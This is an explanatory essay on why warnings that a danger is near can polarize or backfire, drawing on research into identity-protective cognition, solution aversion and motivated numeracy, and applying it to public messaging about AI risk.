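# Why warnings that a danger is near can divide an audience: identity-protective cognition, solution aversion and AI risk

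## What it means for a warning to backfire

A warning backfires when it leaves part of its audience less worried than they would have been without it. Researchers have looked for this effect in messages about smoking, vaccines, gun laws and climate change, and more recently artificial intelligence. Much of the argument is about the common technique of presenting a danger as soon, nearby, or likely to affect people like those being warned.

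UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Some participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2060. Others read the same forecast with the date moved up to 2026. Readers may react differently to the early date, even if it seems the better way to get their attention. Suppose one reader is a nurse who already thinks technology companies need stricter laws, and another is an engineer who likes new gadgets, distrusts regulators and has friends who laugh at talk of AI danger. The early date might make both more worried, affect only the nurse, or push the two further apart by making the engineer less worried.

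### Four terms

A proximity message presents a danger as close in time, place or social group, or as likely to affect the reader personally. A dentist gives a general warning by telling a patient that sugar rots teeth, and a proximity message by pointing to the X-ray and saying that this molar will be gone by spring. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, call the technique "proximising" and spell out the reasoning that its users often leave unstated. On this reasoning, people can more easily picture a close danger and see how it concerns them, so they should worry more, feel more exposed and eventually do more about it. People also tend to care less about an outcome the further off it is, which is another reason to present a danger as close in time.

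Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished an accuracy motive, the desire to find the true answer, from a directional motive, the desire to reach a particular answer. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may recall the exams she passed more readily than the ones she failed, and believe she is predicting her results fairly. In Kunda's account, though, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so a strong enough case can still lead them to a conclusion they don't want.

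In identity-protective cognition, the directional motive is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one belongs to. For example, supporters of two football clubs watch the same tackle and disagree about whether it was a foul. A fan who sided with the referee against his fellow supporters would gain nothing and would make things awkward with them. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, applies much the same logic to politics. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), he points out that an ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change have no real effect on the risk that citizen faces or on the laws that governments pass. But once the group treats a belief as a sign of membership, it does affect how the citizen gets on with friends. Disagreeing with the group then does the citizen more harm than being wrong about the climate, so Kahan considers this kind of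 reasoning perfectly rational for the individual. Some of the experimental support for the theory comes from studies of unfamiliar technologies.

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists, or that it is serious, because the proposed remedy conflicts with one's values. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that much scepticism about science comes from dislike of the remedies rather than of the problem itself, and found support for this on environmental questions and crime. Campbell later gave an everyday example in Scientific American's *Why Some People Resist Advice on How to Behave in the Pandemic*. An introvert with plenty of food at home loses little by accepting that a virus is dangerous and staying in, but an extrovert who lives for parties and bars loses a great deal, and so has a reason to hope that the experts are exaggerating.

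Identity protection and solution aversion often affect the same people, since party loyalty and opinions about regulation tend to go together. An experimenter can separate them by changing either the speaker or the remedy while keeping the other the same. If doubt fades when a respected member of the group endorses the warning, it came from identity protection, and if it fades when the speaker offers a different remedy, it came from solution aversion.

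### Four outcomes and one equation

Two groups, such as two political parties or technology pessimists and optimists, may differ in how worried they are about AI before they read a warning. Afterward, worry may rise by the same amount in both groups, which is called parallel updating. It may also rise by different amounts, rise in one group and stay the same in the other, or rise in one and fall in the other.

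Researchers usually sort these outcomes out with a regression equation:

Y = b0 + b1·Message + b2·Group + b3·Message×Group

Y is a person's level of worry. Message is 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for those who did not. Group is 0 for the group that starts out more worried and 1 for the less worried group. Without a message, the more worried group's average worry is b0, and b2 is the less worried group's average minus b0. The effect of the warning is b1 in the more worried group and b1 + b3 in the less worried one. The interaction, b3, is the difference between the two effects. Researchers use it to test whether a trait such as party is a moderator, meaning that it changes the size of a message's effect.

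The scores below are invented. They stand for group averages on a scale from 1 (not at all worried) to 7 (extremely worried).

| Invented outcome | More worried group | Less worried group | Gap | b1 | b3 | b1 + b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | | | |
| Both rise equally | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Both rise unequally | 6.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
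| One stays still | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| One falls | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

A message polarizes its audience when b3 widens the gap between the groups, as in the last three rows. It backfires when b1 + b3 is negative, which happens only in the last row. In the row with 6.6 and 4.1, the message is polarizing because the gap has grown by half a point, yet it has made both groups more worried. That result should satisfy a campaigner who wants as much concern as possible, but it is a setback for one who needs the two groups to agree.

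An unequal rise can also narrow the gap. If the groups ended at 6.1 and 4.6, b3 would be +0.5 and the gap would shrink to 1.5. The gap is a safer measure than the sign of b3, which depends on which group the researcher codes as 0. The overall average is also a poor guide. In the row where one group falls, with groups of equal size, it rises only from 5.0 to 5.05, and researchers who looked at nothing else would conclude that the message did almost nothing.

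Communication researchers also call backfire the boomerang effect. Hart and Nisbet (2011), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, collect earlier cases, including anti-smoking messages that made people more inclined to smoke and anti-litter messages that made them more inclined to litter. The effect can occur in only part of an audience. In one study they cite, appeals to save energy raised consumption among households that were already very efficient.

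### What the numbers can and cannot prove

Polarization and backfire need separate tests, because a study can easily find evidence of one without the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four combinations of message and group has 100 people and that answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the row where one group falls, the 95% interval for the interaction of −0.7 runs from about −1.3 to −0.1, which excludes zero. The interval for that group's change of −0.3 runs from about −0.7 to +0.1, which includes zero. Such a study would have decent evidence of polarization but no solid case for backfire, even though its chart would show the group's average falling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.3 points, the researcher would need nearly 400 people from the less worried group with the message and as many without it.

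The comparison has to be with people who saw no message, which is especially important for proximity messages. Suppose the less worried group scores 4.0 with no warning, 4.5 after a distant warning and 4.2 after a near one (these figures are also invented). The near warning was 0.3 points less effective than the distant one, but it didn't backfire, because the score still rose above 4.0. An experiment with only the near and distant versions could not distinguish this case from one in which the near warning pushed the score below 4.0. A study can also omit the direct comparison between near and distant messages. Brügger and colleagues describe one in which a poster about local climate impacts was more effective than no poster, while a poster about a global impact was not. Since the researchers never compared the two posters directly, the result is only weak evidence that the local one worked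 better.

Group averages can also hide backlash in individuals. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) defines backlash for a single person as a difference with the wrong sign between the attitude that person would express after the information and the one they would express without it. Nobody can observe both attitudes in the same person, so researchers use averages within subgroups. A rise of 0.1 in the less worried group's average could mean that everyone rose by 0.1, or that six people in ten rose by 0.5 and four fell by 0.5. Guess and Coppock accept that their method can therefore prove that somebody moved the wrong way when the average has the wrong sign, but can't rule it out when the average has the right sign.

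An audience can polarize without anyone reasoning badly. Kahan gives a made-up example in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on human-caused climate change. All six judge its findings to be three times as likely if humans are the cause as if they are not, so by Bayes' rule, each should triple the odds they held before seeing it. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5 to 1 and ends at 1.5 to 1, which raises her probability from 33% to 60%. Rita, a Republican, starts at 0.01 to 1, so her probability rises only from 1% to 3%. The other two Republicans had already read the study and taken it into account, so their odds don't change. On Kahan's numbers, the gap between the party averages grows from 38 percentage points to about 55, even though no one is biased. An AI warning could produce the same pattern if one group had already heard the forecast many times. Kahan argues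 that to show motivated reasoning is the cause, an experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and change what people stand to gain or lose by believing it.

### Two predictions about nearness

Nearness might help by making mistakes more harmful to the people who make them. Experimenters usually create accuracy motives by raising the stakes of a wrong judgment without making any particular answer more attractive, and Kunda found in her review that people then think harder. Participants who expected to justify or defend their judgments, for example, relied less on first impressions. This matters for Kahan's point that individuals lose almost nothing by being wrong about politics. A clerk who reads that AI may take her job by 2060 can share her friends' view without consequence. If the date is next year, the same view could lead her to miss the chance to retrain or save. She has a reason to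 get the answer right even if her friends would not like it, so the group should influence her less and the gap should widen less, or even close.

This argument works best where a belief guides something the reader can do, as when the clerk can retrain. If the near danger is a catastrophe that only governments or AI companies could prevent, her private opinion still makes about as little difference to her own life as it did before. Trying to be accurate also doesn't always make a reader more alarmed. Kunda describes experiments on unwelcome policies, such as higher college tuition, in which some participants expected the policy to affect their own lives. Those participants found strong arguments more persuasive than the others did, and weak arguments less persuasive. A warning with an early date and thin evidence might therefore fail to persuade the readers who consider it most carefully.

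The opposite prediction is that a near warning will widen the gap, because it makes the remedy seem near too. A reader who dislikes regulation can easily accept a forecast of danger in 2060, because any new law is also decades away. If the danger is forecast for next year, the law seems close as well. Brügger and colleagues argue more generally, about climate change, that when a danger seems close, people attend more to the concrete costs and inconveniences of dealing with it and feel more pressure to make changes they do not want. Some respond by avoiding the subject or denying that it is their responsibility, and some by doubting the danger. In Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), Campbell says that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". On this view, a near warning could backfire among people who strongly dislike the expected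 remedy.

In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine. The women with more to lose from being wrong were therefore more doubtful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that personal stakes make people more accurate. The experiment shows that the article persuaded some women less than others, but a backfire would require heavy consumers to end up less worried than if they had never read it.

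Construal level theory, which concerns how distance changes the way people think, complicates both predictions. As Brügger and colleagues summarise it, people judging a policy due in the far future rely on their general values, while people judging one due soon give more weight to concrete details, including what others around them think. If that carries over to AI, an early date might make a libertarian object less to regulation on principle but think more about its price and the opinions of friends. Solution aversion that comes from abstract values could then weaken with nearness while identity protection grew stronger, and nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

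People can be motivated both to think carefully about an issue and to defend their side of it. Kunda discusses a study of messages for and against raising the drinking age to 21. People who felt personally affected thought about the issue more thoroughly than people who did not, and they also raised proportionally more objections to the side they disagreed with. The participants also differed in how extreme their initial opinions were, so Kunda treats the study as only suggestive. If the finding holds, an experiment that varies how near a danger seems could show no effect either because readers did not care or because the two motives had opposite effects on them.

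The best way to test the two predictions against each other is to change the remedy. If near warnings fail because people resist the remedy, they should fail mainly among people who dislike it, and less often once those people hear of a remedy they can accept. Brügger and colleagues expect nearness to increase action only where people see the available responses as acceptable, feasible and effective. Climate experiments have not settled the matter. In their review, *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, Rode and Ditto found that making climate change seem closer mostly had little effect on people's attitudes, though in a few studies local messages narrowed the gap between the parties.

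## How worldview shapes reactions to an unfamiliar technology

Most Americans had taken sides on climate change long before researchers began testing messages about it, so climate experiments can't easily show how a divide begins. Nanotechnology, the making of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, was a better subject. In a national survey in December 2006, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, gave some people two short paragraphs about it and found that readers with different values formed different opinions. The experiment, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009, is the closest precedent for AI in the years when few people had an opinion about it.

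### Two scales for values

Cultural cognition, the theory behind the experiment, grew out of work by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people notice the dangers that fit their idea of a good society. If an activity is dangerous, others have grounds to restrict it and blame whoever does it, so people who already disapprove of the activity believe in the danger more easily than people who admire it. Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that someone who admires business should tend to doubt that factories cause harm, while someone who blames business for inequality should tend to believe it.

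Kahan measures values on two scales. The first runs from hierarchical to egalitarian. Agreeing that the push for equal rights has gone too far moves a person toward the hierarchical end, and wanting wealth shared more equally moves them toward the egalitarian end. The second runs from individualist to communitarian. Complaints about government interference count as individualist, and the view that society must meet everyone's basic needs counts as communitarian. Earlier researchers had used a separate scale for each outlook, so the same person could score high on both hierarchy and equality, which is impossible when the two are opposite ends of one scale.

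Hierarchical individualists tend to be conservative and Republican, and egalitarian communitarians liberal and Democratic, but many people with strong worldviews are not strong partisans. Kahan and his colleagues wrote the questions on the worldview scales for Americans, and he suspects that a direct translation into Swedish or Portuguese would work poorly.

White men in the United States worry less about environmental dangers than women and minorities do. Kahan considers this "white male effect" the strongest survey evidence for his theory. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, he and his colleagues traced the whole difference to white men with hierarchical values, and the difference was largest among those who were also individualists. Kahan argues that these men get much of their status from positions of authority in industry and government, so a claim that industry is harmful threatens them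 more than it threatens others. The survey results fit this explanation, but they can't show that the threat to status causes the doubt.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan and colleagues recruited about 1,850 adults from a large national research panel. Everyone read two neutral sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. About 1,500 people read nothing more, while about 350 also read a paragraph on its possible benefits and another on its possible risks, in random order. The benefits included stronger materials, food containers that kill bacteria, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The risks included harm to people who breathe in the particles, damage to the environment and invisible monitoring devices. Participants then chose one of four answers, ranging from risks greatly outweighing benefits to benefits greatly outweighing risks.

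Kahan reports that among people who had read only the neutral sentences, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 61% of egalitarian communitarians expected more benefit than risk. Reading the same two balanced paragraphs opened a gap of 63 percentage points between the groups, with 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians expecting more benefit than risk.

Those percentages are predictions from a statistical model that holds earlier familiarity with nanotechnology constant. The raw averages in the 2008 working paper changed much less. In the table, 1 means that risks greatly outweigh benefits and 4 means the opposite.

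| Group | No information | Information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
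| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Without information, egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more positive than hierarchical individualists, but with it they were 0.24 points less positive. The difference in how the two groups reacted was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it covers only a difference in the predicted direction. Each group's average includes everyone on its side of the sample's midpoint, many of whom barely lean that way, which may partly explain why the averages moved so little. The direction of the result is more reliable than the 63-point gap.

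Party mattered less than worldview. Republicans and Democrats started at the same level and ended 0.12 points apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Liberals and conservatives did react differently, but the gap between them did not widen, because liberals went from 0.12 points more positive than conservatives to 0.09 points less positive. A researcher who had asked only about party could easily have concluded that the information did not divide people.

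The nanotechnology experiment can show polarization but not backfire, because its text was balanced and wasn't meant to move readers in either direction. A warning that danger from AI is near is one-sided, and we can't infer from the experiment whether such a warning would make hierarchical individualists less concerned than they were before.

Kahan and colleagues also used the experiment to test whether people come to like nanotechnology as they learn more about it. Some researchers had inferred this from earlier surveys, in which the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. The no-information group showed the same pattern: 81% of people familiar with nanotechnology saw more benefit than risk, against 47% of the unfamiliar. But the familiar people were also less worried about guns, nuclear power, mad cow disease and gay marriage, which their knowledge of nanotechnology can hardly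 explain. More likely, people who worry little about such things are also more inclined to read about new technology. White men with doctorates and individualist values were especially likely to have heard of nanotechnology. When the experimenters gave the information to people who knew little about it, the group's average opinion did not change. Similarly, a survey in which frequent users of AI worried least about it would not show whether using AI had reduced their worry or whether less worried people used it more.

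### Changing the expert and the application

Researchers later ran two experiments to find ways to narrow the split. In one, summarised in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009), they attributed the arguments about nanotechnology to fictional policy experts. Readers tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. Readers with different worldviews tended to converge when they saw experts who shared their values on both sides of the debate.

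The other experiment gave balanced information but varied which use of nanotechnology the text emphasised. When the text emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When it emphasised monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. A text about companies making money by cleaning up the environment did not please everyone, although the researchers had hoped it would.

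To the researchers' surprise, texts describing how nanotechnology could help with arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons made people see nanotechnology itself as riskier overall. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that anxiety about the poison or the weapon carried over to the technology. If they are right, a frightening example can raise worry about whatever appears beside it, including the proposed remedy. Kahan and Rejeski warn that all these experiments used artificial texts and invented experts, and they ask for field trials before anyone bases a communication strategy on the results.

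### Why rejecting a true warning can make sense

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, relies on Kahan's point that disagreeing with one's group can harm a person more than being wrong about a danger. Suppose a man sells farm equipment in a town where nearly everyone dismisses climate change, and bad climate policy would cost him $50,000 over his lifetime. If the chance that his opinion decides the policy is one in ten million, holding the correct opinion is worth half a cent to him. If accepting the science gives him a 1% chance of losing a customer worth $2,000, his expected loss is $20, or 4,000 times as much. These figures are invented, but the expected loss would still be far larger with almost any realistic figures.

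People can protect their standing with their neighbours without understanding climate science. They only have to know what their neighbours think, and most people are good at that. But when everyone reasons this way, voters fail to agree on dangers that threaten all of them. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", by analogy with herders who each gain by adding a cow to a shared pasture and together ruin it.

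The salesman could also accept the science and keep quiet about it. The argument therefore depends on the further assumption that hiding a belief from the people one lives among is harder or less pleasant than not holding it. That seems plausible if the belief comes up at dinner every week, but less so if nobody mentions it.

Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans have not split over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off harmful radiation. This makes the nanotechnology result somewhat awkward for the theory. In 2006 hardly anyone knew what their friends thought of nanotechnology, so nobody risked much by holding the wrong view of it. Kahan answers that people share a general attitude toward technological danger with others like them and apply it to new cases. But the individualists in his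 account resist claims that a technology is dangerous because accepting them would justify restrictions on business, which is very close to solution aversion. Kahan and his colleagues later examined the role of the proposed remedy in an experiment reported in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*.

### One table of numbers, two subjects

If people reject evidence because they don't understand it, those who are good with numbers should disagree less. If they reject it to protect their standing, skill with numbers should not reduce disagreement and could increase it, since a skilled person faces the same social pressure and is better at finding reasons to dismiss the evidence. Kahan and colleagues tested these two ideas on 1,111 US adults in the spring of 2013. They used a nine-problem test to measure each person's numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason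 with numbers, and then showed everyone a small table of results from an invented study.

For some participants the table was about a cream for skin rashes. For others it was about whether cities that banned concealed handguns saw crime rise or fall. The numbers stayed the same, and the experimenters swapped the column headings so that the correct answer was sometimes good news for the cream or the ban and sometimes bad news. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* works through an example of the gun version:

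| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants saw only the counts. A hasty reader notices that crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in only 75, or that it rose in only 107 of the cities without one, and concludes that bans increase crime. The proportions support the opposite conclusion, because crime fell in a quarter of the cities with a ban and only a sixth of those without one.

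Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. Among the top tenth in numeracy, three-quarters answered the skin-cream version correctly, but only 57% answered the gun version correctly. Participants' politics made no meaningful difference to their answers about the cream. On guns, liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the correct answer was that it increased crime.

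Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who had solved three of the nine numeracy problems with people who had solved seven. Among the less numerate, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than if it hurt their side. Among the more numerate, the difference was 45 points. They concluded that numerate people keep working when the quick answer is unwelcome and stop when they like it, a pattern they called motivated numeracy.

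The two gaps differ by an estimated 20 points, but the true difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. A participant with average politics was also 26 points more likely to solve the gun problem when the correct answer was that crime had increased. Kahan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that many people of all political leanings already thought a ban would not work. People's expectations about the result, as well as their party, affected how well they read the table.

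### What the replications found

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran the largest test of motivated numeracy in the United States, reported in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. In January 2022 they gave the same numbers to 2,355 adults from a nationally representative panel, about twice the original sample. Each participant saw the numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

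Stagnaro and colleagues confirmed the partisan bias, finding that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But the estimated benefit of greater numeracy was almost exactly the same whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the estimated bias was smaller among more numerate people. Political fit made a difference of 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, although this gap was not statistically significant.

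Other attempts to replicate the finding had given varied results. In 2021, Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, fixing their analysis before they collected the data. Stagnaro and colleagues list it among the studies with mixed results, while other researchers call it an unsuccessful replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans Kahan's two worldview scales and tables about immigration. They too found the bias but no extra polarization among the most numerate. An Australian team did replicate the original finding.

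In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and colleagues gave 1,114 Americans a version of the task about COVID-19 and found no partisan bias. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Those topics had divided the parties for much of the pandemic, so partisan disagreement about a topic is evidently not enough to make people misread data about it.

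A guest post on Kahan's project blog, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), defended the original study by questioning whether one of the early failed replications was convincing, and Kahan and Peters argued that small convenience samples could miss the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues chose their panel to meet that objection, after one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. Their result is hard to dismiss. People do read numbers somewhat more accurately when the answer suits their side, but there is now little reason to think this bias is generally stronger among people who are good with numbers.

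### Honest disagreement

Two people who want only the truth can also diverge after seeing the same evidence. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), Druckman and McGrath object that findings on climate opinion fit motivated reasoning no better than they fit citizens who try to be accurate but differ in which evidence they find credible. Kahan's own example of Democrats and Republicans reading one climate study shows how different starting beliefs can widen a gap. Differences in trust can even divide people who began with the same belief.

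Suppose Ruth and Carl both give a 50% chance that a new material does more good than harm. A company chemist writes that it does, and an environmental campaigner writes that it does not. Ruth thinks the chemist is four times as likely to write this if it is true as if it is false. She thinks the campaigner would object either way, so the objection doesn't change her estimate. By Bayes' rule, the chemist's claim moves her odds from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. Carl trusts the campaigner as much as Ruth trusts the chemist, and he thinks the chemist would praise the material regardless, so he ends at 1 to 4, or 20%. They are now 60 points apart, although neither wanted a particular answer to be right.

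The nanotechnology paragraphs did not come from rival sources, but readers' past experience could have divided them much as differing trust in sources would. People who knew only that nanotechnology involves very small things had almost nothing to judge it by until they read in the longer text that it was an industrial product that might be harmful to breathe in. A reader who thought of asbestos then had reason to become more worried, while one who thought of food scares that came to nothing had reason to dismiss the risk. The responses to the fictional experts don't settle the matter either, since readers may have sided with experts like themselves out of loyalty or because they expected such people to be right more often.

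Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise a related objection to motivated numeracy. If someone expects gun bans to reduce crime and the table seems at first to show the opposite, they have good reason to check the sums, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. Only numerate people gain much from checking, so they could end up further apart even if they have no wish to defend their party. The 26-point surprise in the original experiment fits this explanation well.

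Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate belief from identity by measuring both. Participants were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched what they already believed about the topic. After accounting for this, a match with their political identity still added 8 points, down only slightly from 9.3. Prior belief therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the partisan bias, unless the survey questions failed to capture how strongly people held their views. Defenders of the identity-protection theory can also ask where differences in trust come from. If Carl distrusts chemists because his friends do, group loyalty has influenced his conclusion even if he weighs the evidence honestly.

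Campaigners would need a different approach depending on which explanation is right. If Carl doubts the chemist's word, a study from a laboratory he respects should change his mind. If he fears his friends' disapproval, even a perfect study may have little effect on him until one of those friends accepts it.

In a 2020 experiment on climate change, Bayes and colleagues induced different motives in Republicans. Both the wish to be accurate and directional goals, such as connection with other people, had important effects on participants' opinions. This is better evidence that motives matter than any comparison between the parties, because the researchers assigned motives at random, so the groups should not have differed beforehand in what they believed or whom they trusted. But since all the participants were Republicans, we can't infer from the experiment how much of the gap between Republicans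 and Democrats comes from motives.

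## When people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy

If individualists doubt a danger because they dislike the restrictions that would follow, they should doubt it less when the same claim comes with a different remedy. Campbell and Kay tested this by keeping the scientific claim the same and changing the proposed remedy.

### One forecast with two remedies

Campbell and Kay ran one correlational study and three experiments, with between 120 and 188 participants each. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. Some saw a policy that emphasised regulation such as a carbon tax, while others saw one that emphasised the free market, with innovative green technology as an example. Everyone also said how much warming they themselves expected.

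Duke Today reports that 55% of Republicans expected at least as much warming as the forecast when the policy was market-friendly, but only 22% did when it was regulation. The policy made no difference to Democrats. In *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a wider gap for Republicans, 64% against 17%, and says about 80% of Democrats agreed with the scientists with either policy.

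Another of the experiments was about air pollution that harms the lungs. Sunstein describes a follow-up among Republicans alone that strengthened the conclusion.

The crime study is the most useful of the four for judging the theory because the unwelcome remedy was a conservative one. Participants considered how often violent home break-ins happen. Some were given looser gun laws as the proposed solution, and others were given tighter ones. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the break-ins when the solution was looser laws. This may be because frequent violent break-ins strengthen the case for keeping a gun at home, which gives someone who hates that conclusion a reason to hope they are rare. Kay concludes that nobody should regard one political side as simply hostile to science.

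Campbell said in Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014) that the term "puts a label and framework around" something that earlier work on motivated reasoning had already suggested. He and Kay added controlled tests on several issues.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Sunstein calls the climate result "powerful evidence" that hostility to costly regulation motivates many sceptics. That seems too strong for experiments of this size. Suppose 120 participants split evenly by party and by remedy, with 30 people in each of the four groups. The difference of 33 percentage points among Republicans would then have a 95% interval from about 10 points to about 56. The estimate of how much more Republicans reacted than Democrats is less certain still. If 80% of Democrats agreed in both versions, its 95% interval would run from about 2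 points to 64. On these figures, an effect probably exists, but it could easily be a third of the size that newspapers reported.

The percentages may also exaggerate how much people's estimates changed. A Republican who expects 3.2 degrees of warming counts as accepting the forecast, while one who expects 3.0 degrees counts as rejecting it. If many Republicans were close to the cutoff, a remedy that lowered their estimates by a fifth of a degree could greatly reduce the percentage who agreed.

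Comparing two remedies also doesn't show which of them changed belief. If 22% of Republicans would have agreed with the forecast when it came with no remedy, then the market policy raised belief and the regulation had no effect. If 55% would have agreed, then the regulation lowered belief. Only the second case would be a problem for a campaigner whose warning mentions new laws.

There doesn't seem to be a published direct replication of the 2014 experiments, one that reuses the same texts and questions on a larger sample. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. A handful of other experiments have applied the idea to different subjects.

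*Not My Pandemic*, a study of 438 participants by researchers at Texas Tech University and SUNY Buffalo, tested solution aversion on COVID-19. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the virus when the text they read highlighted government regulation. When it highlighted market-oriented solutions, liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of the vaccines. Only the conservatives' response is solution aversion in the strict sense, because it involved doubting the problem rather than opposing a policy.

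In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) chose issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ beforehand, and paired them with liberal or conservative solutions. In four experiments, the two groups then disagreed about the problems. The gap arose partly because people who disliked a solution played the problem down, and partly because people who liked it played the problem up. The researchers call the second effect solution attraction. The findings suggest that a remedy can create a partisan divide over a danger that did not have one, as well as deepen an existing divide.

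Kafka and colleagues, however, measured how important or concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved, not whether they believed a fact about it. A fair-minded person might change those answers when the remedy changes. For example, if a town council hears that its bridge has a crack and the only available repair would cost ten years of its budget, a councillor could reasonably give the bridge lower priority without doubting that the crack exists. The 2014 climate question does not have this weakness because it was about degrees of warming, and the cost of a carbon tax has no bearing on how hot the planet will get.

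Remedies can also give people information about a problem. Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay (2025) studied diversity training at work and pointed out that making it mandatory could signal that discrimination is serious, and so lead more people to acknowledge it. It could also annoy people who resent compulsion, and so drive political opinions further apart. The same may well hold for other dangers. Someone who hears that a government wants to ban a chemical outright may infer that the chemical is dangerous, or may become irritated and decide that it's harmless.

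### The remedy or the badge

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership". A libertarian who belonged to no group could still doubt climate change because he disliked carbon taxes. Identity-protective cognition requires a group, because the person is protecting their place in it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since people may object to what a remedy does or to who proposes it. A Republican voter may dislike a carbon tax because it will raise the price of petrol, or because it is the kind of policy Democrats propose.

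Each theory makes the following predictions for a Republican who dislikes regulation and reads four versions of the same warning, in which the remedy and its backers vary independently.

| Remedy in the text | Who backs it | Solution aversion predicts | Identity protection predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Democrats | Doubt | Doubt |
| Regulation | Republicans | Doubt | Acceptance |
| Market policy | Democrats | Acceptance | Doubt |
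| Market policy | Republicans | Acceptance | Acceptance |

Campbell and Kay's climate experiment didn't name a party behind each policy, but most American voters know which party tends to favour regulation and could infer it. The experiment therefore came close to comparing Democratic regulation with a Republican market policy, and both identity-protective cognition and solution aversion predict the result they found. Telling the two theories apart requires the unusual pairings, in which Republicans back regulation or Democrats back a market policy.

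Even with this design, the experimenter has to ask participants how they feel about the remedy itself. If a Republican senator endorses a carbon tax, some Republican voters will start to like carbon taxes, so solution aversion would also predict less doubt. If the endorsement reduces doubt among people who still dislike the tax, the tax's association with a party explains the change.

The existing studies offer some evidence that people react to the content of a remedy and some that they react to which party it helps. In the crime study, Campbell and Kay sorted people by their views on gun control and not by party, which favours the first explanation, though those views and party overlap a good deal. But Kafka and colleagues found that their results partly involved zero-sum beliefs, meaning beliefs that one party can gain only at the other's expense. Someone who worries about which party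 will benefit from a solution is thinking about party as well as policy, so Campbell's own later work probably undermines the clean separation he made between the two in his remark to VICE News.

### Emission limits and geoengineering

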